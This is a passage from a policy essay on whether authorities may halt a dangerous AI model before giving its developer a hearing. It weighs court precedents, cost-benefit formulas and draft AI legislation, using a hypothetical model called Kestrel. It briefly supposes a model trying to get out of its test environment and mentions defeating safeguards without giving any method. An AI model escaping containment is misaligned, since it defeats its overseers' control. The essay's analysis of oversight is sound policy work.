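The Court thought that losing disability benefits was usually less harmful than losing welfare, because people can receive them without being poor, and anyone who won a later hearing got back pay. It admitted that the wait for a decision could exceed a year and that the length of a wrongful loss matters. A hearing before benefits stopped would add little accuracy, since most cases turned on medical reports, and Eldridge could already read his file and answer in writing. If benefits continued until the hearing, most people would demand one, and the government would recover little of what it had paid to those who lost.

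Some of this applies directly to AI. Kestrel's transcripts are more like X-rays than eyewitness testimony, so letters between engineers might settle most disputes about them. A developer that can keep selling until its hearing also has the same reason to demand one as a person whose benefits continue until theirs. But the case gives little support to orders like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Eldridge was given the reasons, access to his file and a chance to reply before his payments stopped. He could also recover the missed payments if he won, whereas Norvane might never win back its customers.

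The economic version of this reasoning is slightly older. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, argued that legal procedure should minimise the sum of the expected harm from mistakes (the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do) and the direct cost of lawyers, judges and everyone else's time. It makes no sense to spend an extra dollar on procedure to prevent 99 cents' worth of expected harm.

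When an AI model has been halted, the direct cost of a hearing hardly matters. If a two-week hearing costs $5 million and the halt costs $30 million a day, the hearing costs as much as four hours of the halt. An authority can easily afford good lawyers and experts, but their work may take too long.

Richard Posner later became a judge and turned the idea into a formula. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a distributor of surgical staplers wanted a temporary order to keep its contract until the trial. Posner (1986) wrote that a judge should grant such an order only if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the chance that the party asking for the order will win at trial, Hp is the harm to that party if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hd is the harm to the other party if the judge wrongly agrees. The judge can add harm to outsiders to either side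 of the comparison.

### A rule for the time before the ruling

A similar formula works for Kestrel, with the public as the party that wants protection. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, h the daily chance of a disaster if it is, L the loss from that disaster, and C the daily cost of a wrongful halt. Leaving Kestrel on has an expected cost of p × h × L per day. Switching it off has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C per day, because the halt is wrongful only if the model is safe. Halting during the review is better when

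p × h × L > (1 − p) × C

If the review takes T days, both sides of the comparison are multiplied by T, so the better choice stays the same. Kaplow (2012) makes the same point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof*. The high stakes that people often cite do not by themselves justify the high standard of proof, because they make it worse to acquit a guilty person as well as to convict an innocent one, and increasing both harms by the same factor does not change which is greater.

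To illustrate the rule, suppose a disaster would cause a loss of $1 trillion and has a 0.001 chance of happening each day, while a wrongful halt costs $30 million a day.

| Chance that Kestrel is dangerous | Expected daily cost if it runs | Expected daily cost if it is off | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $28.5 million | Halt first |
| 1% | $10 million | $29.7 million | Hear first |

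The tipping point is C ÷ (h × L + C), or about 2.9%, far below "more likely than not", the usual standard in American civil cases. Kaplow suspects that people like the 50% standard mainly because it is an obvious number. In medicine, he points out, nobody would decide on surgery or chemotherapy just by asking whether the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill. A doctor also considers how much the treatment would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one. In the formula, 50% is the right threshold only if a day of running a dangerous model is as harmful as a day of wrongly halting a safe one. In this example it is 33 times as harmful.

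A longer review still makes a wrong choice more expensive. At 5%, leaving Kestrel on costs $21.5 million a day more than halting it, or about $300 million over two weeks. A faster review is also worth paying for whichever choice the Authority makes. Each day saved is worth $28.5 million if Kestrel is halted at 5%, and $10 million if it is left on at 1%. A permanent panel of judges and engineers, ready to start the same day, would cost much less than that.

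The lengths don't cancel exactly, because the disaster can happen only once. But with these figures, a review would have to last over three years before holding the hearing first became the better option at 5%.

### If developers stop reporting faults

The formula treats each order separately, but an unfair halt may also make developers less willing to report faults.

Suppose that an unreported fault stays hidden for 100 days and has the same 5% chance of being dangerous. Its expected cost is then 100 times $50 million, or $5 billion. Suppose also that a review takes 18 days, as long as Anthropic's models were off. At 5%, halting first saves $21.5 million a day for 18 days, or $387 million per order. That saving disappears if every 13 halt-first orders make developers hide one fault that they would otherwise have reported. When the evidence is stronger, it takes many more lost reports to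 change the result:

| Chance that the halted model is dangerous | Saving from halting first, over 18 days | Lost reports per 100 orders that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.4 billion | 8 |
| 10% | $1.3 billion | 26 |
| 20% | $3.2 billion | 63 |
| 50% | $8.7 billion | 175 |

If developers would normally report 20 faults a year and the Authority issues four orders a year, all at 5%, a 1.5% fall in reporting would make it better to hold a hearing before halting. If the orders were all at 50%, reporting would have to fall by 35%. The studies of fairness and compliance found small effects, and hardly anyone has studied disclosure by companies, so a fall of 1.5% is quite possible and one of 35% seems unlikely. An authority that worries about losing reports should therefore raise its threshold for halting rather than give up halting before a hearing. If one report were lost for every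 five orders, the tipping point would rise from 2.9% to about 8.3%.

This calculation assumes that holding the hearing before the halt would keep the reports coming, but a quick hearing afterward or compensation might do so almost as well. In the stapler case, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond, which the other side could claim against if the temporary order was wrong. An AI law could require the government to compensate companies for wrongful halts. This would move the cost from Norvane to the public without reducing it, and would give Norvane less reason to hide a fault. But the bill for an 18-day wrongful halt could reach $540 million, and officials who had to explain it might become too reluctant to halt anything.

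### Nobody knows the probabilities

The choice depends heavily on numbers that officials would have to guess. Even the illustrative figures are more alarming than they look, since a daily chance of 0.001 means a 31% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster within a year. Changing one assumption at a time moves the tipping point a long way:

| Assumption | Chance of danger above which halting first is cheaper |
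|---|---|
| The figures used so far | 2.9% |
| Daily chance of disaster of 1 in 10,000 | 23% |
| Daily chance of disaster of 1 in 100 | 0.3% |
| Loss of $1 billion | 97% |
| Loss of $1,000 trillion | 0.003% |

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk sets the threshold for property damage at $1 billion. If a loss of that size is the worst that Kestrel could cause, the Authority should be almost certain before it halts the model without a hearing. So officials can't rely on the legal label "catastrophic" alone to decide whether to halt a model before a hearing, and they need to say what kind of disaster they expect.

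Experience does not always provide the missing numbers either. About 3.7 million people received disability benefits in 1974, yet the two sides in *Mathews* gave error rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court gave these figures little weight. Posner admitted that the factors in his formula usually can't be quantified, and offered it as a way to organise a judge's thinking, not as a new legal standard.

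Testing can help, but it is limited when the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to releasing a model. In its example, a regulator starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the harmful behaviour would appear in about 1 run in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 runs without a failure before approving the model. If it would appear in 1 run in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. Current testing can easily manage the smaller number but not the larger.

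Norvane could therefore struggle to prove that Kestrel is safe from a rare failure, so a halt that lasted until it did might never end. A low threshold makes more sense for a short halt that the Authority can extend only with stronger evidence.

The Authority could also publish its assumptions about h, L and C before any case arises, so that officials can't adjust them to suit a particular company. Reviewers could later check p against the Authority's record. If officials claimed a 5% chance of danger each time and 60 halts in a row turned out to be wrongful, they were probably exaggerating, since such a run would happen less than 5% of the time if their estimates were accurate. But there are so few frontier models that it could take many years to collect 60 cases.

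### When the possible loss is enormous

If the loss is $1,000 trillion, which is one way to price near-extinction of humanity, the tipping point is about 1 in 33,000. An anonymous tip from a competitor might be enough to meet that standard, and nearly every frontier model would meet it. In the earlier example of 100 tested models, 2 of the 83 that passed were dangerous. That is 2.4%, far above the tipping point, so the Authority would have to halt even the 83 models that passed.

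Part of the mistake is to increase the loss, L, without lowering its probability, h. A model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a costly cyberattack tomorrow has a far smaller chance of ending humanity tomorrow. But lowering h doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone can always imagine a loss large enough to offset the lower probability.

Posner observed that a criminal court can be sure of never convicting an innocent person only if it convicts nobody, and then punishment no longer deters crime. An authority regulating AI has the reverse problem, since it can be sure of never leaving a dangerous model running only if it halts every model. That would also end the benefits of AI, so any workable law has to accept that some dangerous models will be missed.

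One solution is to require a minimum of evidence, such as a test result that a second team has reproduced, before any halt, however large the feared loss. A rumour could still justify a quick test. Suppose a rumour gives Kestrel a 1% chance of being dangerous. The test from the earlier example catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If Kestrel fails it, the chance rises to about 7.5%, and the Authority should halt the model under the original figures; a pass lowers the chance to about 0.2%. Testing Kestrel for a day while it runs has an expected cost of $10 million, about a third of the cost of halting it for that day.

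This minimum would sometimes be a mistake, because a government might have strong intelligence about a model that its testers can't reach, and waiting for a test could delay action too long. But without any minimum, decisions about which models stay online would depend on who can describe the worst disaster.

### Repeated halts and political orders

An authority that halts models at a 5% chance of danger will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Twenty halts of 18 days each would avoid an expected loss of about $18 billion, and the wrongful ones would cost about $10 billion. But the public would see 19 mistakes and no disaster, and after a few years legislators might well take the power away. The formula leaves out this risk, which is another reason to act at a somewhat higher probability than 2.9% and to keep the halts short.

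Developers also change their behavior when they expect halts. Kaplow distinguishes deterrence from chilling, in which fear of a mistaken penalty discourages useful conduct. A developer that expects a halt may test its models more carefully, or it may not build a useful model. The medical comparison is weaker here, because patients don't become ill or healthy in response to the doctor's threshold.

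The same company could also face one halt after another. If a panel clears Kestrel and the Authority immediately issues a new order on the same evidence, Norvane may lose a year to temporary halts. A law can prevent this by requiring new evidence for a second halt.

Political misuse is harder to fix because the formula relies on officials to estimate p honestly. If some orders are pretexts aimed at safe models, an order is weaker evidence of danger. Suppose that honest orders concern models with a 5% chance of being dangerous and pretexts concern models with no chance. Once more than about two in five orders are pretexts, the average chance falls below 2.9%, and it would be better to hold a hearing before every halt. Most governments probably don't use pretexts that often most of the time, but Judge Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, so the share isn't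 zero. The formula also leaves out the damage to politics if companies learn that they can lose their business over criticism.

### Harm from the halt itself

C covers the harm from wrongly halting a safe model, but halting a dangerous one does some harm too. A hospital that relies on Kestrel loses it either way. So does a company that uses it to find and fix security holes in its own software, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5. If losing that help raises the daily chance of a trillion-dollar cyberattack by 1 in 40,000, the halt costs another $25 million a day. At 5%, halting now then costs $53.5 million a day and leaving Kestrel on costs $50 million, so holding the hearing first is cheaper.

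A halt can also do immediate damage that a quick restart won't undo, such as driving customers to a rival. The length of the review then does affect the choice. If every wrongful halt costs an extra $200 million, however short, then at 5% halting first is cheaper only when the review takes nine days or more. For a shorter review, the Authority does better to leave the model running until the panel rules. Regulators therefore have some reason to create very fast hearings, because waiting three days for a hearing before a halt may be worthwhile even when waiting three weeks is not.

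In many cases the Authority could avoid both extremes. It could limit Kestrel to users whom Norvane has checked, or make Norvane block all requests about industrial control systems. If such a restriction removed 90% of the danger at 20% of the cost of a halt, the total cost at 5% would be $10.7 million a day, with $5 million from the remaining danger and $5.7 million from the restriction. That is much less than the cost of a full halt or of doing nothing, and the restriction would also be the cheapest option at 1%. But it works only if Norvane can apply it reliably, and Anthropic could not do that with the nationality limit in June.

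### Posner and Vermeule against Holmes

Someone has to estimate these numbers during an emergency, and courts can either check the estimate closely or defer to the government. The law professors Eric Posner (Richard's son) and Adrian Vermeule argued for deference in *Terror in the Balance*, a book about American policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the excerpts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they write that in emergencies "judges should get out of the government's way" unless the government's position has no rational basis.

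The argument starts from a tradeoff between security and liberty. A well-run government has already made every change that would improve both, so any further gain in security requires giving up some liberty. Judges have less information and expertise than the government, so they have no reason to expect to choose a better balance. The government will make mistakes, but judges can't reliably tell its bad decisions from its good ones.

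Posner and Vermeule also answer three common objections. Critics say that officials panic, but they reply that fear can also overcome inertia, and that judges panic too. Critics say that a majority will sacrifice the rights of minorities, but they reply that it could just as easily demand too much liberty. Critics also fear that emergency powers become permanent, but they find no evidence that this has happened in the history of American security policy. A critical review from the Brennan Center called these replies cogent but accused the two professors of sleight of hand elsewhere in the book.

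Holmes (2009), a political theorist, replies in *In Case of Emergency* with a story about his daughter, who lay in a coma after a fall and needed a blood transfusion. Two nurses rushed in, one with the blood and the other with her chart. The first read out the blood type on the bag, and the second read out the type on the chart. Then they swapped and did it again. They knew that delay could be dangerous, but they took the time to check because people in a hurry can make fatal mistakes. Holmes sees urgency as a reason to follow rules, because staff can practise them in advance and have no time to work out a procedure when disaster strikes.

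Holmes also distinguishes urgent threats from new ones. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters can follow set steps. Nuclear terrorism was a new kind of threat that would last for decades, so the government had time to consult and change its mind. For such threats, Holmes recommends rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. NYU Law Magazine quotes his complaint that without these rules the Bush administration gained the flexibility "to shoot first and aim afterward".

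The two sides disagree less about an AI halt than they seem to. Posner and Vermeule object to judges who overrule the government, whereas the nurses' check involved no judge, lawyer or appeal. It supports a second reading of the test results before an order goes out, but not a two-week hearing. Formalities can also block useful safeguards. Holmes mentions a five-step checklist that cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months. An office that protects research subjects then banned it because patients and staff had not given informed consent. Requiring an AI authority to complete every formality first could likewise keep it from switching off a dangerous model.

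Posner and Vermeule's argument is weaker on information. They assume that the government knows more than anyone who might correct it. The government may know more than a judge about a terrorist plot, but Norvane knows more about Kestrel than the Authority does. They also assume that a rational government has already made all the changes that would improve both security and liberty. The easily avoidable errors in the Defense Department's cases against Anthropic and Xiaomi suggest otherwise. Their point about expertise holds up better for the final judgment on risk, where a judge like Feldman, who blocked the drilling ban, may demand evidence that nobody can produce in time.

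For an urgent but familiar danger, such as a published method of defeating a model's safeguards, the Authority could write a script like the nurses'. One engineer would rerun the test while another checked the version of the model and the filter. An official would then call the developer's engineer on duty, read out the finding, and ask whether it was wrong and whether a narrower order would work. If nobody answered within the hour, the order would go out anyway.

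If there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, an hour's delay adds about $2.1 million in expected harm and avoids about $1.2 million in expected losses from a wrongful halt, for a net cost of about $0.9 million. An 18-day wrongful halt costs $540 million, so the delay breaks even if it prevents one such mistake in about 600 orders. If the model is already attacking a power grid, the chance of danger is close to 100% and the daily chance of disaster is far higher than 0.001, so the Authority should switch it off and make the call afterwards.

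## Can a regulator act first and hear the company afterwards?

American courts have let officials act before a hearing for more than a century if waiting would be dangerous. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. The warehouse company refused to hand them over. It argued that the Constitution entitled it to a hearing first, and that there was time for one because the poultry would keep for another three months.

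In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city could seize and destroy poultry its inspectors considered unfit to eat without holding a hearing first. The Court reasoned that guarding the poultry until a hearing was over would cost money and might not work. The inspectors' opinion was not final, because the owner could sue them afterwards, and they would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been unfit. But the city had also stopped the rest of the warehouse's business until the warehouse handed over the poultry, which the Court said seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". An AI authority that shut down all of a company's products over a fault in one of them could expect a similar reaction.

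In 1972 a dam holding back coal waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people. Congress later required the Interior Department to stop a surface mine at once if a violation put the public in immediate danger. Mine operators challenged this power, and a lower court blocked it, partly because three orders against one company were overturned on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981).

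The justices thought the law defined an emergency specifically enough, as a danger that a rational person would not accept for as long as it took to fix. An operator could ask for relief and get an answer within five days, and an order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. The Court thought the three reversals showed that the review worked. That is only partly convincing, since the company had already lost a lot of money by then. The Court added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result, so an agency's record in earlier emergencies can count against it.

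*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) addressed how long a regulator can delay the later hearing. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to the agency. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days after that. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this schedule of up to 90 days. It weighed how much the delay would hurt him, why the agency needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. A mistake was unlikely because the grand jury, independent of the FDIC, had already found probable cause of a crime.

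Nine years earlier the Court had objected to a much shorter delay. A state had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after tests found drugs in one of his horses, and he was likely to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything.

A halt on Kestrel would be closer to the trainer's case than to the banker's, because Norvane could lose most of its customers in 90 days and no grand jury has looked at the evidence. The public has far more at stake than in horse racing, so a court would probably still allow the halt, but it would have good reason to insist on a hearing within days. If a second team, independent of the officials who want the halt, has reproduced the test, its result could provide some of the outside check on the evidence that a grand jury provides.

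All these cases concern property or jobs. In *Hodel* the Court repeated an older statement that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned", so a developer might seek an earlier hearing by arguing that an order restricts its speech. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a system for approving releases. An order that stopped researchers from publishing their work would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

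### Pilots, failing companies and a weedkiller

Three American systems show what these principles look like with deadlines attached.

| | Aviation | Failing financial companies | Pesticides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can do | Ground a pilot or an airline | Take over the company and wind it up | Stop sales and use |
| First review by a judge | Within 5 days of a petition, with the order in force | Within 24 hours, before the takeover | At an expedited hearing, if the manufacturer asks for one |
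| What follows | A hearing within 30 days and a final decision within 60 | An appeal, with the takeover already under way | The order lapses unless the agency moves to cancel the product within 90 days |

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the emergency order and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, hears the appeal. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, a pilot must surrender the certificate as the order instructs. The pilot then has two days to challenge the claim that there is an emergency, and ten days to appeal the order as a whole. The hearing usually takes a day or two, with witnesses and cross-examination. If the NTSB finds no emergency, the U.S. Code (2020) requires a stay, so the pilot can fly until the appeal is over.

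Failing financial companies get a hearing before the government takes them over, but it is short and limited. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Treasury secretary can place such a company under the FDIC's control after making seven findings, one of which is that its default would seriously harm American financial stability. If the company doesn't consent, the secretary petitions a federal court in Washington. As the Hoover Institution's *Bankruptcy Not Bailout* explains, the judge then has 24 hours to notify the company, hold a closed hearing and rule, and may review only two of the findings: that it is a financial company and that it is in default or close to it. If the judge doesn't rule in time, the takeover goes ahead automatically.

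Merrill (2013), in testimony to a House committee, objected that this makes the courts "rubber stamp" a decision already made. He also thought the procedure violated the First Amendment, because anyone who discloses the case can go to prison for up to five years. Some secrecy makes sense, since news of the petition could start a run on the company, but it also prevents the company from objecting publicly.

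Dodd-Frank limits the judge to questions that are fairly easy to answer, which would suit AI. A judge can't decide in a day how likely Kestrel is to cause a disaster, but can check whether the test took place, whether a second team reproduced it, whether Norvane still runs the version that failed, and whether a narrower order would work. Dodd-Frank's weakness is that nobody outside the government reviews the main reason for the takeover, the danger to the financial system, even afterwards. An AI law could leave the likelihood of disaster out of the first review and have a panel of experts assess it a week or two later.

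The pesticide power comes closest to a power to halt a product. In August 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency used it for the first time in almost 40 years, against DCPA, a weedkiller used on crops such as broccoli and onions. The agency had concluded that exposure during pregnancy could disrupt the baby's thyroid hormones. The manufacturer soon gave up its right to sell the product, so the evidence was never tested at a hearing.

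### The emergency review that pilots kept losing

Congress created the five-day review in 2000 because of Bob Hoover, a famous air show pilot. FAA inspectors thought he had flown badly and looked frail, and the agency grounded him even though several doctors had found him fit. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that in the first six months of the new review, the NTSB's chief judge rejected all 24 petitions, six on procedural grounds and 18 after considering them. When AVweb asked him what could justify a stay, he replied that "it would be hard to think of any".

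The pilots lost because an NTSB rule requires the judge to assume that everything the FAA alleges is true and decide only whether such conduct would be an emergency. When the NTSB proposed revising the system in *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), pilots' associations and several companies asked it to drop the assumption. The FAA wanted to keep it, because five days is too short to find facts and a full hearing follows soon anyway. The business aviation group NBAA (2012) reported that the board kept the assumption.

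At least one later petition has succeeded. In a case the NTSB described, the FAA accused a pilot of leaving a drug test early, but he had returned to the same facility within about three hours, paid for another test and passed it. The judge concluded from this that he posed no immediate danger and granted his petition. A pilot can therefore win by showing that immediate action is unnecessary, though he can't win by disputing the FAA's facts.

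Under the same rule, Norvane could point out only at the full appeal, not at the first review, that the replica of the power grid used a factory password. If a wrongful halt costs $30 million a day, correcting it after five days rather than 60 would save $1.65 billion. The FAA is right that a judge can't hear a dozen witnesses in five days, but checking a password, a version number or a log takes minutes. The first review could accept documents on points like these and leave everything else for the appeal.

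The full appeal seems to catch mistakes. The FAA revoked the certificate of an air carrier called Air Trek by emergency order, but the NTSB later found that the evidence did not support the case. In 2002 pilots, mechanics and others appealed 61 decisions by the NTSB's judges to the board and won 15 of those appeals, about 25%, according to AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002*. That figure isn't the FAA's error rate, because it includes ordinary cases as well as emergencies and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The board's decision can also be challenged in court. Bea, a federal appeals judge, wrote about a 22-year-old pilot who lost her licence without a hearing, won it back before one of the NTSB's judges, lost again before the board, and then went to court.

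### Emergencies that are years old

One of the 24 early petitions came from a pilot named Esser. The FAA accused him of flying 13 trips in January 1999 with an expired medical certificate. It revoked his licence about 17 months later, when his medical certificate was valid again, and called the case an emergency. The judge agreed, reasoning that the word "emergency" can cover serious matters as well as urgent ones.

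Another petition came from Baird, an aircraft dispatcher at Continental Airlines. The FAA had found gaps in her school's training records. When she learned of this in March 2000, she promptly sent proof that she had done the training. She heard nothing for five months, and then the FAA issued an emergency suspension. The judge called the silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the suspension, because he had to accept the FAA's claim that she could not prove her qualifications.

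*Acting unethically?*, from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that when the FAA has let a case go stale, it still gets around the time limit by alleging that the pilot is unqualified and seeking an emergency revocation. The weedkiller case was old too, since the Environmental Protection Agency had first demanded the missing safety studies in 2013.

A danger can still be real after a regulator has known about it for months, and the regulator shouldn't have to wait any longer to act. But the longer it has known, the weaker its excuse for not hearing the company first. An AI authority should have to state in the order when it first learned of the fault. If it has known for three months, it had time to call Norvane and ask for its side.

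### Why are some emergency powers so rarely used?

The FAA's orders produced 24 petitions in six months, while the pesticide power went unused for decades. No company is publicly known to have gone through the 24-hour review under Dodd-Frank.

The simplest explanation for why regulators seldom use these powers is that emergencies are rare. This probably accounts for most of the Dodd-Frank record, because few financial companies are large enough to endanger the whole system, and an older law covers ordinary bank failures. It is less persuasive for pesticides, where the EPA spent 11 years trying to get the studies on DCPA before it used its emergency power. That delay suggests that the power was hard to use or that officials were reluctant to use it.

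Fear of litigation may partly explain that reluctance, as it did for at least one official in the Davis-Besse case, but the number of orders can't show whether it does. This explanation fits the contrast between the agencies, since a pesticide maker can afford a long legal fight and most pilots can't. But the FAA also has an easier legal test to meet, so the contrast doesn't show whether the test or the fear of litigation matters more. A manufacturer may also quietly withdraw a product when officials mention an emergency order. No order would then be counted, and the agency would appear reluctant to use its power even though the power had worked.

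An AI authority's first years will be just as hard to interpret. If it issues no orders, it may be timid, or developers may be fixing faults after a phone call. A record of the orders its staff drafted but never sent would help distinguish the two. Rare use also leaves officials and judges without practice. No judge is known to have tried to review the takeover of a giant company within 24 hours, and a first attempt during a financial crisis could easily go wrong. The Authority and its judges could rehearse once a year, using a fictional AI model and the real deadline.

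### Judges who are not there

US government funding lapsed on 1 October 2025. The NTSB's *Notice of Unavailability* (2025) told pilots that the agency had sent home all its administrative law judges and could not hold any hearings, "emergency or non-emergency". Pilots could still file documents, but nobody would read them until the office reopened. The shutdown lasted 43 days, longer than the 30-day deadline for a judge to finish an emergency hearing. Staffing is thin even in normal times, and the NTSB's *Office of Administrative Law Judges* lists only three judges and a vacancy for the whole country.

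Expiry dates are the usual protection against an order that drags on because nobody hears the appeal. Under the surface mining law, officials had to hold a hearing within 30 days or lose the order, which gave them a reason to be quick. But an order with an expiry date may lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. If Congress had shut down the Authority's judges for 43 days, a 30-day limit would have put Kestrel back online with its fault unrepaired. Without the limit, Norvane would have waited all 43 days for a hearing it was entitled to. It would be better to pay for the judges several years in advance and name substitutes from other courts.

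An expiry date does little if officials can renew the order by signing it again, since twelve 30-day orders keep a model off for nearly a year. A law could let the Authority issue the first order alone, but require a panel's approval for the second and stronger evidence each time. By the third order, the Authority has had two months to examine the model, so an unfinished investigation should no longer be enough to justify renewal. There should be an exception for a developer that withholds logs or blocks tests, because it could otherwise stall until the order expired.

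### Paying for a wrongful halt

In 1908 the Supreme Court thought the warehouse was "amply protected" because it could sue the inspectors. The Court cited a Massachusetts case about officials who had killed a man's horse because they thought it had a contagious disease. The Massachusetts court accepted that officials could act without a hearing in an emergency, but not that the owner had to bear the loss if they were wrong.

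That protection has largely gone. Federal law now shields officials from most such lawsuits, and the government pays only in limited circumstances. In aviation cases, those who win can recover their lawyers' fees if the FAA had no substantial justification for its case, as Air Trek did, but not compensation for lost business. Companies worth more than $7 million generally can't claim, which rules out every frontier developer.

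An agency can also avoid paying compensation by withdrawing a weak case at the last moment. The FAA dropped a case against two people before the hearing, and in 2010 the D.C. Circuit agreed with the NTSB that the two could not recover their fees because no judge had ruled in their favour. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Anthropic's models without a ruling, so a similar compensation rule would not have helped Anthropic even if the order was a mistake. To close this loophole, a panel would need the power to rule on a halt after the Authority had lifted it.

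Officials would have less reason to worry about compensating a company for a wrongful halt if the money came from a fund that all developers paid into. If the fund covered a fifth of the loss, it would pay Norvane $108 million for an 18-day wrongful halt that cost the company $540 million. Norvane would still lose $432 million, so it would still have a strong interest in a quick hearing. The Authority could deny payment to a developer whose own missing records had caused the mistake.

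### What a later hearing can't restore

The Chicago inspectors wanted to destroy the poultry, and no court could have brought it back. Deleting Kestrel's weights would be just as final, and deletion is rarely necessary. Once the model is off, the remaining risk is that somebody steals or restarts it. The Authority could reduce that risk by having Norvane move one encrypted copy offline and erase the others. Norvane and the court would each hold half of the key. If the panel later cleared the model, Norvane could have it running again within days.

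The Supreme Court's doubt about guarding the food also applies to storing the weights, because any existing copy can leak. If thieves were already inside Norvane's network and nobody could move the weights to safety, deletion might be the only way to stop them. An order to delete should therefore require a separate finding that storage would fail, and should wait for the hearing in all but the most extreme cases.

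A company's lead over its rivals is harder to protect. Norvane could keep its engineers working on Kestrel in a sealed laboratory during the halt, so that it lost sales but not research time. This would be reasonable if the danger came from criminals using the public version, but reckless if the model had tried to get out of its test environment, because the danger would then be in the laboratory.

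### When another government has to carry out the order

An international body could decide within an hour to halt Kestrel, but it would have to ask the country where Norvane runs its servers to switch the model off, and that country would act under its own law. If the law requires a hearing before any shutdown, Kestrel keeps running until the hearing is held. If the country's courts grant a stay, Kestrel comes back on while the international appeal is still going. If the model runs in four countries, it isn't fully off until all four have shut it down.

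States would therefore need to pass laws in advance that give an international body's emergency orders immediate effect. At least in the United States, these laws would still have to provide a hearing afterwards, because American courts don't let a treaty override constitutional rights. The conditions from *Hodel* and *Mallen* would apply to an American company even if the order came from abroad. For American courts to uphold its orders, the international body would need a clear definition of an emergency, an independent check of the evidence and a prompt hearing.

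The review could be split between a national judge, who would have a day to check that the order was genuine and named the right model, and an international panel, which would examine the evidence within two weeks. But judges will accept this split only if they trust the panel. In the *Kadi* cases, European judges did not trust the UN's procedure. The panel would need to share enough evidence to show a national court that its review was real.

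The members would have to share the cost of compensation, because a host country that has to pay for the international body's mistake will hesitate before obeying its next order. If Norvane is a foreign company, the host government might also use the halt to take the model for itself from the sealed copy of the weights, so Norvane would have good reason to want half of the key kept in another country.

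## How do current AI bills and treaty drafts balance speed against the right to be heard?

Laws covering pilots, mine operators and pesticide makers already let officials act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards, and members of Congress have now drafted such a law for AI. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce switch off a frontier model at once and hold the hearing within weeks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, but the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the full procedure.

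### The first 45 days

If the Secretary thinks Norvane's Kestrel presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view, even without a technical assessment. Norvane must first get notice, a chance to reply and a chance to fix the fault, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. In that case, the Secretary must send a written explanation of the decision with the order. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so an hour might be enough.

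The order takes effect when Norvane receives it. It must describe what creates the danger "with reasonable particularity", set a timeline for compliance and list the conditions for lifting the order. If Norvane could remove the danger, the order must also describe the repair. Anthropic complained in June 2026 that a letter it received from the Commerce Department lacked this kind of detail.

The deadlines then run as follows, if both sides use all their time:

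- Day 10 is the last day on which Norvane can ask for an expedited hearing.
- Day 40 is the last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, because the Secretary has 30 days from the request.
- On day 45 the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- On day 135 a final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it.

Norvane can shorten the wait by asking for a hearing on the first day. The decision is then due by day 30, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision. But if a halt costs $30 million a day, those 30 days would cost $900 million. Pilots, by comparison, get a first review within five days. The bill also lets Norvane apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. This faster route is probably better for a simple mistake, such as a test of an old filter,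 although the developer's right to see the evidence applies only to the hearing.

The lapse dates give the Secretary a strong reason to decide on time. If Norvane has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order before deciding the case, and can't sign a second provisional order on the same facts. A long enough delay therefore puts Kestrel back online. Final orders are easier to prolong. The Secretary can renew one every 90 days without limit, as long as each renewal rests on a new finding about the facts at that time. The evidence doesn't have to get stronger, so a developer could stay offline for years while officials investigated.

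Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any fine-tuned or merged copy of Kestrel, and any later Norvane model trained largely on Kestrel's outputs. This prevents Norvane from renaming the model and carrying on, but it also keeps a repaired Kestrel off until the Secretary agrees that the repair works. If Norvane's engineers fix the fault in two days and the Secretary takes the full 14 days to reply, the delay costs $420 million.

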